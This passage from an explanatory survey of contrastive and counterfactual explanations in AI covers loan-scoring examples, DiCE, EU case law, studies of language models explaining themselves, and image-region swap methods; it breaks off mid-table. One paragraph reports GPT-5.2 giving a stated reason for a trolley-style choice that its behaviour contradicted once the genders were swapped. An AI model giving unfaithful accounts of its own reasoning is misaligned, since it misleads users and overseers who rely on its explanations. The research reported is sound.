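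A study by Kulesza and colleagues, which Miller also describes, provides contrary evidence. Participants received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and in how many of the underlying causes they covered. The researchers then asked them why the program had recommended each song. Covering more causes improved understanding more than correctness did, and participants liked correct but incomplete explanations least. Miller could reply that a contrastive answer is complete for the question asked, whereas the incomplete explanations in the study were not. That is a fair distinction, but someone who wants to know how the recommender works in general may still need the causes that a contrastive answer omits.

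A short explanation can also be unclear when its features mean little to people. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated fakes, and found that changing a single pixel near the edge of an image was often enough to change the label. One pixel explains very little by itself, and the researchers made sense of it only by mapping all such pixels and noticing that the fakes often had a few grey ones at the edges.

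### What the foil reveals, and who supplies it

According to the third premise, a person who names a foil is pointing to the part of the system they do not understand. If so, the foil would help an explainer tailor the explanation to that person, as people already do for each other. Slugoski and colleagues, in *Attribution in Conversational Context* (1993), found that speakers adjust their explanation of an event to what they believe the questioner knows. In the version Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and explained the assault to someone else. They tended to talk about the circumstances of the fight if they thought this person already knew about George, and about George if they thought the person already knew the circumstances.

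But those speakers had been told what their listener knew, and a foil reveals much less about that. In Miller's imaginary dialogue, the program answers "why spider instead of beetle?" by mentioning the eight legs. The user then asks why it counted eight instead of six, and then how it knows that spiders have eight legs. These are three different gaps in the user's knowledge, and any of them could have led the user to ask about a beetle. A foil may not indicate a gap at all, since the refused loan applicant may understand the bank's rule and simply want a different result.

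Miller presents the fourth premise as both a challenge and an opportunity. He accepts that asking users for a foil they haven't stated may be impractical. He suggests that a program might infer the foil from the user's gaze or gestures, or use the normal case as a default. For example, a program that assesses the risk of glaucoma could compare a patient with typical people without the disease. These are suggestions for engineers to try, so this premise is more a research programme than a finding.

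### From how people explain to what they understand

Even if all four premises are true, they do not show that contrastive explanations will help people understand a classifier, because the evidence mostly concerns how people ask for, choose and give explanations. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020) remarked in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* that researchers had widely recognised that explanation is contrastive, but not how this affects thinking.

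There is also reason to doubt that the habits of ordinary conversation will carry over to classifiers. In Miller's example, "faulty seals" is a better explanation of the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than "oxygen in the atmosphere", although both were necessary, because everyone knows that there is oxygen at every launch. A contrastive answer can safely omit the causes that the fact and the foil share when the listener already knows them, but people often don't know the shared causes of a classifier's decisions. If the program reports that it found eight legs rather than six, the entomologist still does not know whether it uses eyes or stingers, and she may need to know that to predict its next label.

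People can also like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with its truth. In experiments by Lombrozo that Miller describes, participants explained a patient's symptoms either by one disease or by several. They tended to prefer the single disease unless the information they had made the combination much more likely. Explaining can also mislead the person doing it. Williams and colleagues found that people who explained categories to themselves while learning them did better on new items that fitted the pattern and worse on exceptions.

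Some AI researchers have nevertheless treated Miller's first finding as a requirement. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew on the cognitive research for the principle that explanations must be contrastive to mean anything tangible to people. They built a text classifier that highlights words contrastively and illustrated its output with examples.

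Miller would probably reply that he never offered the psychology as a substitute for testing. Miller and colleagues wrote that even a method derived from social science must eventually be tested in experiments with people, because its assumptions may not suit the new setting. On this view, the survey gives AI researchers better hypotheses than their own intuitions would. That is a reasonable defence, but it is more modest than some of Miller's language, such as his claim that his findings were "imperative in many applications".

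Winikoff ran an experiment of the kind Miller wanted, using his goal-driven agents. Participants read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another contrastive explanations and a third none. Winikoff analysed the answers of 104 people. At the end, everyone compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups also did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of their explanations or the amount of detail.

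Trust did differ between people given contrastive explanations and people given full ones. On a five-point scale, the median rating for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and the gap for the drone was the same size. But neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people given no explanation, whose median lay between the two. In two scenarios, people with full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people with none. Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations lower trust. If so, the contrastive ones may have done well mainly because they were less off-putting.

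The experiment provides little evidence about understanding. Winikoff asked participants to rate their own understanding, and those given contrastive explanations rated it higher in one of six scenarios (p = .041). If the explanations made no difference and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would still be about 26%.

In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, a robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the program picked tossing it in the air as the foil. The contrastive explanation therefore left out the fact that the pancake was ready to be flipped, since that was equally true of both methods. Winikoff suggests that participants had not been thinking about tossing.

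He also cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, which found no significant difference in understanding between people given contrastive explanations and people given ordinary "why" explanations. However, those given contrastive explanations were better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

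## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that alters the decision

A refused loan applicant may care less about how the bank's program works than about what would have made it approve the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that companies explain every automated decision this way. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because his income was £30,000 and would have offered it if his income had been £45,000.

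This kind of answer describes how the decision depended on facts about the applicant. It leaves out the program's internal workings, which may involve millions of weights and may be something the bank wants to keep secret. Wachter and colleagues hoped it would still help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time.

### Searching for the closest possible world

The idea of a smallest change comes from David Lewis's book *Counterfactuals* (1973), which analyses sentences of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened". Roughly, Lewis counts such a sentence as true if B happens in the possible worlds with A that are most like ours. Wachter and colleagues instead start from B, the approval of the loan, and look for the closest world in which it happens. Their worlds are much simpler than Lewis's, since each is a list of input features. The search changes some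 features directly and keeps the others fixed, without accounting for how the change could have come about.

The search looks for the input that makes this total as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input and x′ is the changed input that the program searches for. The classifier gives x′ the score f(x′), and y′ is the target score. The function d(x, x′) measures the distance between the two inputs. The number λ (lambda) sets how much missing the target counts relative to distance.

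The program starts from a random x′ and calculates, for each feature, whether a small increase or decrease would lower the total. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats. When it can't lower the total, it raises λ and solves the problem again, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Engineers train neural networks in nearly the same way, except that training adjusts the weights and this search adjusts the input, so the same software can do both. The program can get stuck at a point that no small step improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

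Consider a bank that gives each applicant a score, with all amounts in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debt − 20

Suppose a bank scores applicants by subtracting twice their debt and then 20 from their income, and approves the loan if the score is at least 0. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 40 − 30 − 20 = −10, so the bank refuses. Either raising the income to 50 or reducing the debt to 10 would bring the score up to 0, and the bank would approve the loan.

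To see what λ does, suppose the program may change only the income, counts £10,000 as a distance of 1, and has a target score of 0. With λ at 0.01, the total is lowest at an income of £45,000, because moving closer to the target would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty for missing the target. The total is lowest at £49,500 when λ is 0.1, and at £49,950 when λ is 1. The bank would still refuse someone who earned £49,950, so it has to round the income up or aim for a score slightly above 0.

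### The distance measure chooses the explanation

If the program can change either feature, the answer depends on how it measures distance. It can use raw amounts, or it can divide each change by the feature's typical spread among applicants, say 10 for income and 2 for debt.

| Change that reverses the refusal | Distance in raw units | Distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 40 to 50 | 10 | 10 / 10 = 1 |
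| Debt from 15 to 10 | 5 | 5 / 2 = 2.5 |

Scaling changes the explanation even though the applicant and the bank's rule stay the same. In raw units, the debt change is smaller, so the bank tells the applicant it would have approved the loan if she had owed £5,000 less. After scaling, the income change is smaller, so the bank tells her it would have approved the loan if she had earned £10,000 more.

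Wachter and colleagues recommend scaling as a first choice. Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. To calculate it for income, we find the median income, work out how far each person's income is from it, and take the median of those distances. A few very rich applicants hardly affect the result. The distance is then the sum of the scaled changes:

d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| / MAD of the feature

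Adding up the sizes of the changes, instead of their squares, tends to produce answers that alter only a few features. In the loan example with raw units, the score reaches 0 if the debt falls by 5, or if the income rises by 2 and the debt falls by 4. The squared distances are 25 and 4 + 16 = 20, so a program that uses squares would recommend changing both features. The sums without squares are 5 and 2 + 4 = 6, so a program that uses those would recommend changing only the debt.

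Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. They searched for the smallest changes that would have given each student an average prediction. The network predicted above-average grades for one student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0. With raw squared distances, the search changed his grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. With scaled squared distances, it produced a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33.1. With the MAD measure, it kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

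For the two Black students in the same set of examples, the answers also changed their race to white, which shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an answer leaving race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. Similarly, our applicant can't conclude from an answer about income that her debt did not count.

Scaling makes the units comparable, but it does not measure how hard a change would be. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists the assumption that it does among those people easily overlook. Incomes may vary widely among a bank's customers because they have different jobs, but that does not make it easy for any one of them to earn £10,000 more. The nearest change is also not always the one that makes most sense to people. In a photograph,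 it may be invisible. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) found that people who edit images to explain an error make larger changes than necessary.

### Why the answer may not be contrastive

With a third label, the nearest change may not produce the foil, as happened when "fly" joined "spider" and "beetle". Suppose our bank refers applicants to a loan officer if they score from −5 up to 0. The nearest change that alters the label is now an income of £45,000, which would get the applicant an interview but not the loan. Wachter and colleagues' method can handle this, because the engineer can set the target y′ to the score needed for approval. Many definitions, however, require only that the new label differ from the old one. Buçinca and colleagues observe that existing methods commonly choose the closest alternative, and argue that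 this may not be the one the person had in mind.

Even with two labels, the two kinds of explanation can cite different features. US credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, in practice no more than four. Barocas and colleagues describe a method suggested in the official guidance for finding these reasons. The lender calculates the average score on each factor among applicants whose total was at or just above the pass mark, then looks for the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below that average.

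Suppose the applicants who narrowly passed have an average income of 42 and an average debt of 10, which gives a score of 2. Our applicant is 2 points below them on income and 10 points below on debt, so the principal reason is her debt. This is a contrastive explanation, because it cites the main difference between her and the people the bank approved. The scaled search pointed to her income instead. Barocas and colleagues think the two answers serve different purposes. The principal reason is what counted most against her, while a counterfactual explanation is meant to show her how to get a different result.

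### Several answers, or a range

Several changes may be tied for nearest. If the typical spread of debt were 5 instead of 2, the debt change would have a scaled distance of 5 / 5 = 1, the same as the income change. Every mixture of the two that just reaches the pass mark would also have a distance of 1. The income change suggests that the applicant earns too little and the debt change that she owes too much, but their equal distances give no reason to prefer either explanation. This problem is general. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual explanation. Some are concise but do not exist for every decision, while others always exist but can be very numerous, especially when features can take many values.

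An obvious remedy is to show people several answers. Wachter and colleagues suggested this themselves, and proposed keeping the different results that the search reaches from different starting points. However, many of these may be nearly identical. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built a program called DiCE that looks for a whole set of answers at once and rewards the set for being varied. It makes this total as small as possible:

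average miss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × diversity

The miss is a penalty for each answer that fails to get the desired label. It falls to zero once the score is safely past the decision boundary, so pushing incomes to extreme values does not lower it further. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much closeness and variety matter, and Mothilal and colleagues used 0.5 and 1.

DiCE measures the diversity of a set of answers by calculating the determinant of a table of similarities between each pair, where similarity is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two answers, the determinant is 1 − similarity², so identical answers, which have a similarity of 1, have a diversity of 0. In the loan example with the original spreads, an income of 50 and an income of 51 are 0.1 apart, so their diversity is about 0.17. The income answer and the debt answer are 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 apart, so their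 diversity is about 0.95. DiCE would therefore tend to offer the applicant one answer about income and one about debt.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets about income, loans, credit risk and bail. It could produce up to ten different counterfactuals for a case, and nearly all changed the label. Simpler methods returned more duplicates or failures as the number of counterfactuals grew. As we would expect, DiCE's more varied counterfactuals were further from the original case on average.

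Some counterfactuals were also useless as advice. In one example, a classifier predicted that a single woman of 22 with a high-school education earned no more than $50,000 a year. The counterfactual from DiCE was a married man of 65 with a master's degree, for whom the prediction would have been higher. In another example, a defendant would have got bail if he had been white. He cannot act on that, but someone checking the classifier for racial bias would want to know it. DiCE lets users fix features such as age and sex or limit their range, and Mothilal and colleagues added a filter to remove impossible combinations, such as a person gaining a higher degree while becoming younger.

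They also estimated how much a person could learn from the examples by simulating a reader who gives each new case the label of the most similar example. With at most ten examples, this simulated reader predicted the classifier's labels for nearby cases about as well as LIME, a feature attribution method that used 5,000 samples for each case. This shows that the examples contain useful information, but people may not use it as the simulated reader did.

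A bank could also give the answer as a range. With her debt unchanged, it would approve our applicant at any income of £50,000 or more, and with her income unchanged, at any debt of £10,000 or less. Researchers have tested answers given as ranges in an experiment on house prices. A range tells her more than a single point, since "if you had earned £50,000" leaves open whether £60,000 would also be enough. Under our bank's simple rule, it would be. But a learned classifier might approve her at £50,000 and refuse her at £60,000 because of a quirk in its training data. Barocas and colleagues point out that explanations of this kind usually assume that if a change helps, a larger change in the same direction will help too. A bank therefore needs to check the scores throughout a range before promising it.

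### Features that change together

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all the other variables constant, but in real life they often change too. Suppose our applicant earns the extra £10,000 by starting a delivery business, and borrows £4,000 for a van. Her income is now 50 and her debt 19, so her score is 50 − 38 − 20 = −8, and the bank refuses her again. She did what the explanation described, but in doing so she increased her debt, which the explanation had held fixed.

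Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs to earn more resets her length of employment, so she may still not qualify. If she stays in her job and waits for a raise, both features improve, so she needs a smaller raise than the one given in the explanation. An explanation based on earning $5,000 more is also poor advice if the raise would take six months of exhausting work and she would qualify by then without it.

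Their other objections are that the explanation leaves out the rest of her life and the bank's plans. Spending her savings to pay off debt might get her the loan but leave her without the deposit for a flat. The bank may also have replaced its classifier by the time she reaches the target.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this. They admit that their method treats features as independent, but argue that this is acceptable because one purpose of an explanation is to help people find mistakes in their data. If the bank has recorded a debt of £15,000 and the applicant owes only £10,000, correcting the debt doesn't change her income, so the counterfactual explanation shows exactly how the mistake affected the decision. They add that a model of how the features affect each other would be hard to build and even harder to explain to the public.

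This is a good defence of counterfactual explanations as a way to contest a decision, but not as advice about the future, because an applicant who follows the advice has to act in a world where the features are connected. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) makes a related point formally. Several definitions of what it means for a decision to depend on a feature agree when the features are independent but can disagree when they are not, so a bank would also have to choose a definition.

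DiCE's filter can remove some impossible advice, but Barocas and colleagues argue that to know which changes are realistic for a particular applicant, the bank would have to learn about her job prospects, family and plans. An explanation meant to give her more control over her life would then require her to give up some privacy, and the bank would still be deciding what was best for her.

### What a lender has to disclose

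If there are many correct answers, whoever chooses among them has some power over the applicant. Barocas and colleagues worry that lenders will use this power for their own benefit. A bank that sells debt consolidation, for example, might prefer to tell people about their debts. Showing more answers reduces the lender's power but reveals more of the classifier. In our example, an applicant who knows that the boundary is straight can recover the bank's rule from two answers. If she learns that the boundary passes through an income of 50 with a debt of 15, and through an income of 40 with a debt of 10, she can draw a line through the two points.

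European Union law now limits how much information a company can withhold. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice, 2025, case C-203/22) concerned a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good.

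The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation, although Wachter and colleagues had written in 2017 that the GDPR contained no legally binding one. The court also held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to satisfy this requirement.

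The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations but does not require them. A single nearest change might not be enough, because the Court also said that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. An answer that mentions only income does not reveal that the bank also considered debt. A set of answers that covers every feature would fit the ruling better.

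An expert appointed by the Austrian court had asked for much more, including the formula and the exact intervals within which different data received the same value. With those intervals, the woman could have worked out whether being a year older, for example, would have made any difference. The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrets must show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

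### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A person can use a language model as a classifier by describing a loan applicant in words and asking for a decision. The person can also ask the model what would have changed its decision, but the model may give a change that sounds right and doesn't work. The search of Wachter and colleagues runs the classifier on each candidate, which immediately shows whether the change alters the decision. Researchers test a language model's answer by giving it the changed description in a new conversation and checking whether its decision changes.

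Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) ran this test on seven models and six datasets in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* In one case, a Llama model correctly solved a word problem about a box of sweets that weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to the revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when they gave it that problem. On school mathematics problems like this one, most models reached the target less than 10% of the time. The models did better on most other tasks, though results varied widely. Results also differed greatly depending on whether the model could still see the earlier conversation, which is a good reason to use a new conversation.

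A counterfactual explanation should give the smallest change that flips the label, because a very large change will usually flip it. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how close the models' stated changes were to the smallest one that worked. They used three simple prediction tasks with two to four features, and collected each model's label for every possible combination of values to find the true nearest change for every case.

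When simply asked for a counterfactual, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that changed its own prediction, but it altered far more than necessary. In one task, models predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million. When o3 had to turn a "no" into a "yes", in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Similarly, telling our loan applicant that the bank would have approved her if she had been a millionaire with no debts wouldn't show her the smallest change she needed.

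When the researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little. In a task about personal income, the average share of answers that flipped the label fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks and models, only 15% of answers gave the smallest change that would work. In 1,000 separate questions about which of four houses was closest to another, o3 made no mistakes, so difficulty with measuring distance does not explain this. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 samples of the reasoning that one DeepSeek model wrote out before answering. The model compared distances correctly, but it treated the classifier as another system and never predicted its own answer for the changed house.

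Larger models within a family seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that their own labels would change. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. In some runs, they asked the model to name the words behind its decision before editing them. These edits were smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but they flipped the label less often. An explanation can therefore look better to a human reader while describing the model less accurately. Newer models have since replaced the ones in these flip tests, so the exact percentages are probably out of date.

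Most tests of newer models have instead measured whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with other language models as the observers. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors, depending on the model. But some explanations were badly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to stay on course and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

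In that study, models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some special knowledge of themselves. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of such knowledge in *Would this change your answer?*. They trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the models improved considerably. But a model trained on the same data about another model predicted that model's behaviour just as well. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests for self-knowledge by checking whether a trained model's statements fit its own present behaviour better than the earlier behaviour it learned to describe.

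For many purposes we don't need to settle this, because we can run the changed input. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which one language model proposes edits to another's prompts and measures the effect of each one. In one case, Google's Gemma made a mistake in 26 of 30 attempts to state the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min", although it did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

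## Image regions that separate one class from another

The crested auklet is a small seabird with a tuft on its forehead and an orange beak. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of one, and a birdwatcher asks why it did not answer "red-faced cormorant". A heat map for "crested auklet" might mark the crown, the neck and the beak. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* that many of these regions look much the same in both birds, so the birdwatcher can't tell from the map which ones led the classifier to choose auklet over cormorant.

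A program can answer this kind of question for a loan applicant by changing a number such as income, but adjusting the pixels of a photograph directly is unlikely to produce anything a person can interpret. Goyal and colleagues therefore take their changes from a second photograph. The query image is the photograph whose label needs explaining, and the distractor image is a photograph that the classifier assigns to the foil class. Here the query image shows an auklet and the distractor image shows a cormorant. Their program looks for the part of the cormorant photograph that would do most to change the auklet's label to "cormorant" if it replaced part of the auklet photograph. It marks the beak in both.

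### Swapping cells between two photographs

The method splits the classifier's neural network into two parts, a feature extractor f and a decision network g. The feature extractor turns a photograph into a grid of cells. In the bird classifier that Goyal and colleagues used, the grid is seven by seven, and each of its 49 cells holds 512 numbers that describe one area of the photograph. The decision network uses all 49 cells to calculate a score for each of 200 species.

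The program runs both photographs through f, replaces some of the query image's cells with cells from the distractor image, and gives the mixed grid to g. It never pastes one photograph into the other, although Goyal and colleagues show such composites to help readers picture the change. The mixed grid is

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

Here I is the query image, I′ is the distractor image and f(I*) is the mixed grid. The list a has a 1 for each cell the program replaces and a 0 for each cell it keeps. The matrix P rearranges the distractor image's cells, so that a beak at the top left of one photograph can replace a beak in the middle of the other. The symbol ∘ multiplies each cell by its entry in the list.

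Suppose each image has a grid of only four cells, q1 to q4 for the query image and d1 to d4 for the distractor image. If the beaks are in q2 and d3, then a = (0, 1, 0, 0), P moves d3 into second place, and the mixed grid is q1, d3, q3, q4.

The aim is to replace as few cells as possible. Without that limit, the program could replace all 49, which would exchange one photograph for the other and explain nothing. But finding the smallest set of swaps is impractical. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 ways to replace one cell, about 2.8 million ways to replace two, and more than 400 trillion ways to replace five. The program therefore makes one swap at a time:

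1. It tries every way of replacing one query cell with one distractor cell, and runs g on each mixed grid.
2. It keeps the swap that raises the foil's score the most.
3. If the foil now scores higher than the fact, it stops. Otherwise it looks for another swap among the cells it has not yet used.

Each swap takes at most 2,401 runs of g. The program can miss two swaps that work only in combination, so it does not always find the smallest possible set. Goyal and colleagues also tried a faster version that blends cells in fractions and improves the blend in small steps, much as Wachter and colleagues' search adjusts an applicant's features. On the bird photographs, the faster version found the same solution as the full search in 80% of cases.

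Goyal and colleagues first checked the method on artificial images for which they knew the right answer. Each image was a grid of nine cells, one of which contained a circle, a square or a triangle, and the classifier had to name the shape. The method always swapped the cell that contained the shape.

On the bird photographs, the label flipped after an average of 5.3 swaps (about 11% of the grid) when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 swaps (about 15%) when it was a random one. The difference fits Lipton's remark that a contrastive question works best when the fact and the foil have a lot in common.

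The image region the program selected also depended on the foil. When Goyal and colleagues replaced the distractor image with another photograph of the same species, the program picked the same query cell for its best swap 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the foil to another species. A heat map for the fact alone would not change with the foil. Some agreement across foils is reasonable, since an unusual beak can distinguish a bird from many others.

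Swaps can also help explain a classifier's mistakes. In one case, the classifier labelled a red-winged blackbird "bronzed cowbird". With the correct species as the foil, the program copied in the red wing spot of another blackbird. The spot was not clearly visible in the original photograph, which is probably why the classifier mislabelled the bird. Similarly, if the program swapped the part of the entomologist's photograph where the beetle's antennae lie beside its front legs, she would have a good clue that the classifier had miscounted.

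### Marking the difference without a search

The search takes much longer on larger grids. A 14 by 14 grid has four times as many cells as a 7 by 7 grid, so it has 16 times as many possible swaps, or 38,416. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020) found in *SCOUT* that the search took roughly 50 seconds per image on a grid of this size. That is too slow for a program that has to respond as soon as a student makes a mistake.

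Their own method, SCOUT, combines three heat maps of the query image. The first marks the evidence for the fact and the second marks the evidence for the foil. The third marks the regions that make the classifier confident in its answer. SCOUT reverses the foil map, so that regions with little evidence for the foil get high values, and multiplies the three together:

difference map = fact map × (highest value in foil map − foil map) × confidence map

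Suppose the three maps of the auklet photograph have the following values.

| Region | Fact map | Foil map | Foil map reversed | Confidence map | Difference map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crown | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Neck | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Beak | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The fact map by itself ranks the crown first and the beak last. The difference map highlights the beak because the crown and neck are also evidence for the cormorant.

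Wang and Vasconcelos included the confidence map because ordinary heat maps tend to cover most of the bird. If two species differ only in a small detail, their maps overlap almost completely, so comparing them reveals little. The confidence map is usually much sharper. It can come from the classifier's highest class probability, but they got the best results from a separate network trained to predict how hard an image is to classify.

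SCOUT then swaps the fact and the foil and repeats the calculation on the distractor image, which produces a pair of marked regions. For a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, it marked the throat and the bill. The Laysan albatross has a white throat and a yellow bill, while the sooty albatross has a black throat and bill.

SCOUT doesn't have to try swaps, so it processed 26.5 images per second on the network with the finer grid, more than 1,000 times as many as the search. On a network with a 7 by 7 grid, it was about 70 times faster. It also did slightly better in most tests of whether the marked regions contained body parts that differ between the two species. For similar species, for example, its precision on the first network was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for the search.

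However, regions score well on these tests when they match real differences between birds, so if a classifier relied on the branches behind the birds, a correct explanation of its decisions would score badly.

Avoiding the search has another drawback. Goyal and colleagues' program runs the decision network on every mixed grid, so its full set of swaps is certain to flip the label. SCOUT changes neither image, so it never tests whether a change would alter the label. Its output is therefore a contrastive explanation, although Wang and Vasconcelos call it counterfactual.

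### Matching a beak with a beak

The search accepts any swap that raises the foil's score, even one that makes no sense to a person. In one of Goyal and colleagues' examples, the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues changed the search to favour swaps between matching body parts.

To do this, a program has to recognise that two cells show the same part. The bird classifier's own cells are poorly suited to the job, because the classifier has learned to tell one kind of beak from another, and matching requires all beaks to look alike. Vandenhende and colleagues instead used a second network, which had learned from unlabelled photographs and gives similar descriptions to similar parts. For each query cell, it estimates the probability that each distractor cell is the match. The program then picks the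 swap with the highest total:

log(probability of the foil) + λ × log(probability that the cells match)

The number λ sets how much matching counts, and Vandenhende and colleagues used 0.4.

They also let the program take cells from several distractor images, because a single photograph may hide the beak or show the bird from an awkward angle. More photographs mean more possible swaps, so to save time the program first does a quick comparison of all the pairs of cells, then runs the decision network only on the 10% that match best. The table shows the effect of each change on bird photographs.

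| Version of the search | Swaps that match the same body part | Average swaps to flip the label | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' search | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| With matching only | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractor images only | 13.8% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both, and the quick comparison first | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

Matching alone increased the number of swaps per explanation from 5.5 to 6.8, but the extra photographs reduced it. Even in the final version, only about a third of the swaps clearly involved the same part in both birds.

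Vandenhende and colleagues argue that their explanations still describe the classifier faithfully, because the classifier scores every mixed grid and the second network only influences which swap the program picks. Each set of swaps does flip the label. But if the classifier responds most strongly to a head in place of legs, an engineer would want to know that, and the matching rule makes the program less likely to report it.

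Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, restrict the search further. They use a program to outline the animal in each photograph and allow swaps only within the outlines. On one network, this reduced the average number of swaps from 3.2, with Vandenhende and colleagues' method, to 3.0, and slightly more of the swapped cells contained a recognisable body part.

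The restriction suits a classifier that relies on the bird itself. With Goyal and colleagues' classifier, 97% of the marked regions lay on the bird anyway, so ignoring the background would have hidden little. But if a classifier recognised seabirds partly by the water behind them, the restricted search would still produce an explanation about beaks and wings, and the engineer might never discover that the classifier was using the water.

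### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Researchers have tested these methods on people mainly as teaching aids. Participants study photographs of two similar species with explanations, then name the species in new photographs without them. Answers are scored against the true species, and participants are not asked to predict the classifier's label, so the experiments measure how well people learn to identify the species.

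Goyal and colleagues recruited 26 graduate students who were studying machine learning. Each session taught two species, called Alpha and Bravo, with nine training photographs and five test photographs. During training, participants could compare each photograph with an example of each species. After choosing the wrong species, some participants learned only that they were wrong, some also saw a heat map for the correct species, and others saw the marked regions that distinguish the two species. The test had no examples and no feedback.

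Goyal and colleagues then ran a smaller version, without heat maps, with nine people who knew nothing about machine learning.

| Feedback after a mistake | Test accuracy, 26 graduate students | Test accuracy, 9 newcomers to machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the answer was wrong | 71.09% | 61.7% |
| Heat map | 74.29% | not tested |
| Marked regions from swaps | 78.77% | 72.4% |

People did better with marked regions than with heat maps or no explanation, as supporters of contrastive explanations would hope, but the evidence is weak. The advantage over no explanation reached a confidence level of 87% (p ≈ .13) and the advantage over heat maps reached 51% (p ≈ .49), both below the usual standard of 95%. Chance alone could easily have produced the gap between marked regions and heat maps. Goyal and colleagues accept that this comparison needs further study. Delaney and colleagues estimate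 that an experiment of this design needs more than 100 participants.

The newcomers improved more, by 10.7 percentage points, but this result comes from only 45 short sessions, and Goyal and colleagues report no significance test. The design may also have hidden part of any real effect, because participants saw an explanation only after a mistake. Anyone who answered all nine training questions correctly had the same lesson whichever feedback they were assigned.

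Wang and Vasconcelos found a much larger effect with a different design. They chose the hooded warbler and the Kentucky warbler, which people can't tell apart by colour alone. In a first test, every student answered "don't know" for all 20 photographs. The students then studied ten pairs of photographs in which everything outside the marked regions was dark, and took another test of 20. For comparison, Wang and Vasconcelos ran the same lesson with randomly chosen regions and with the whole photographs visible.

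| What students saw during the lesson | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
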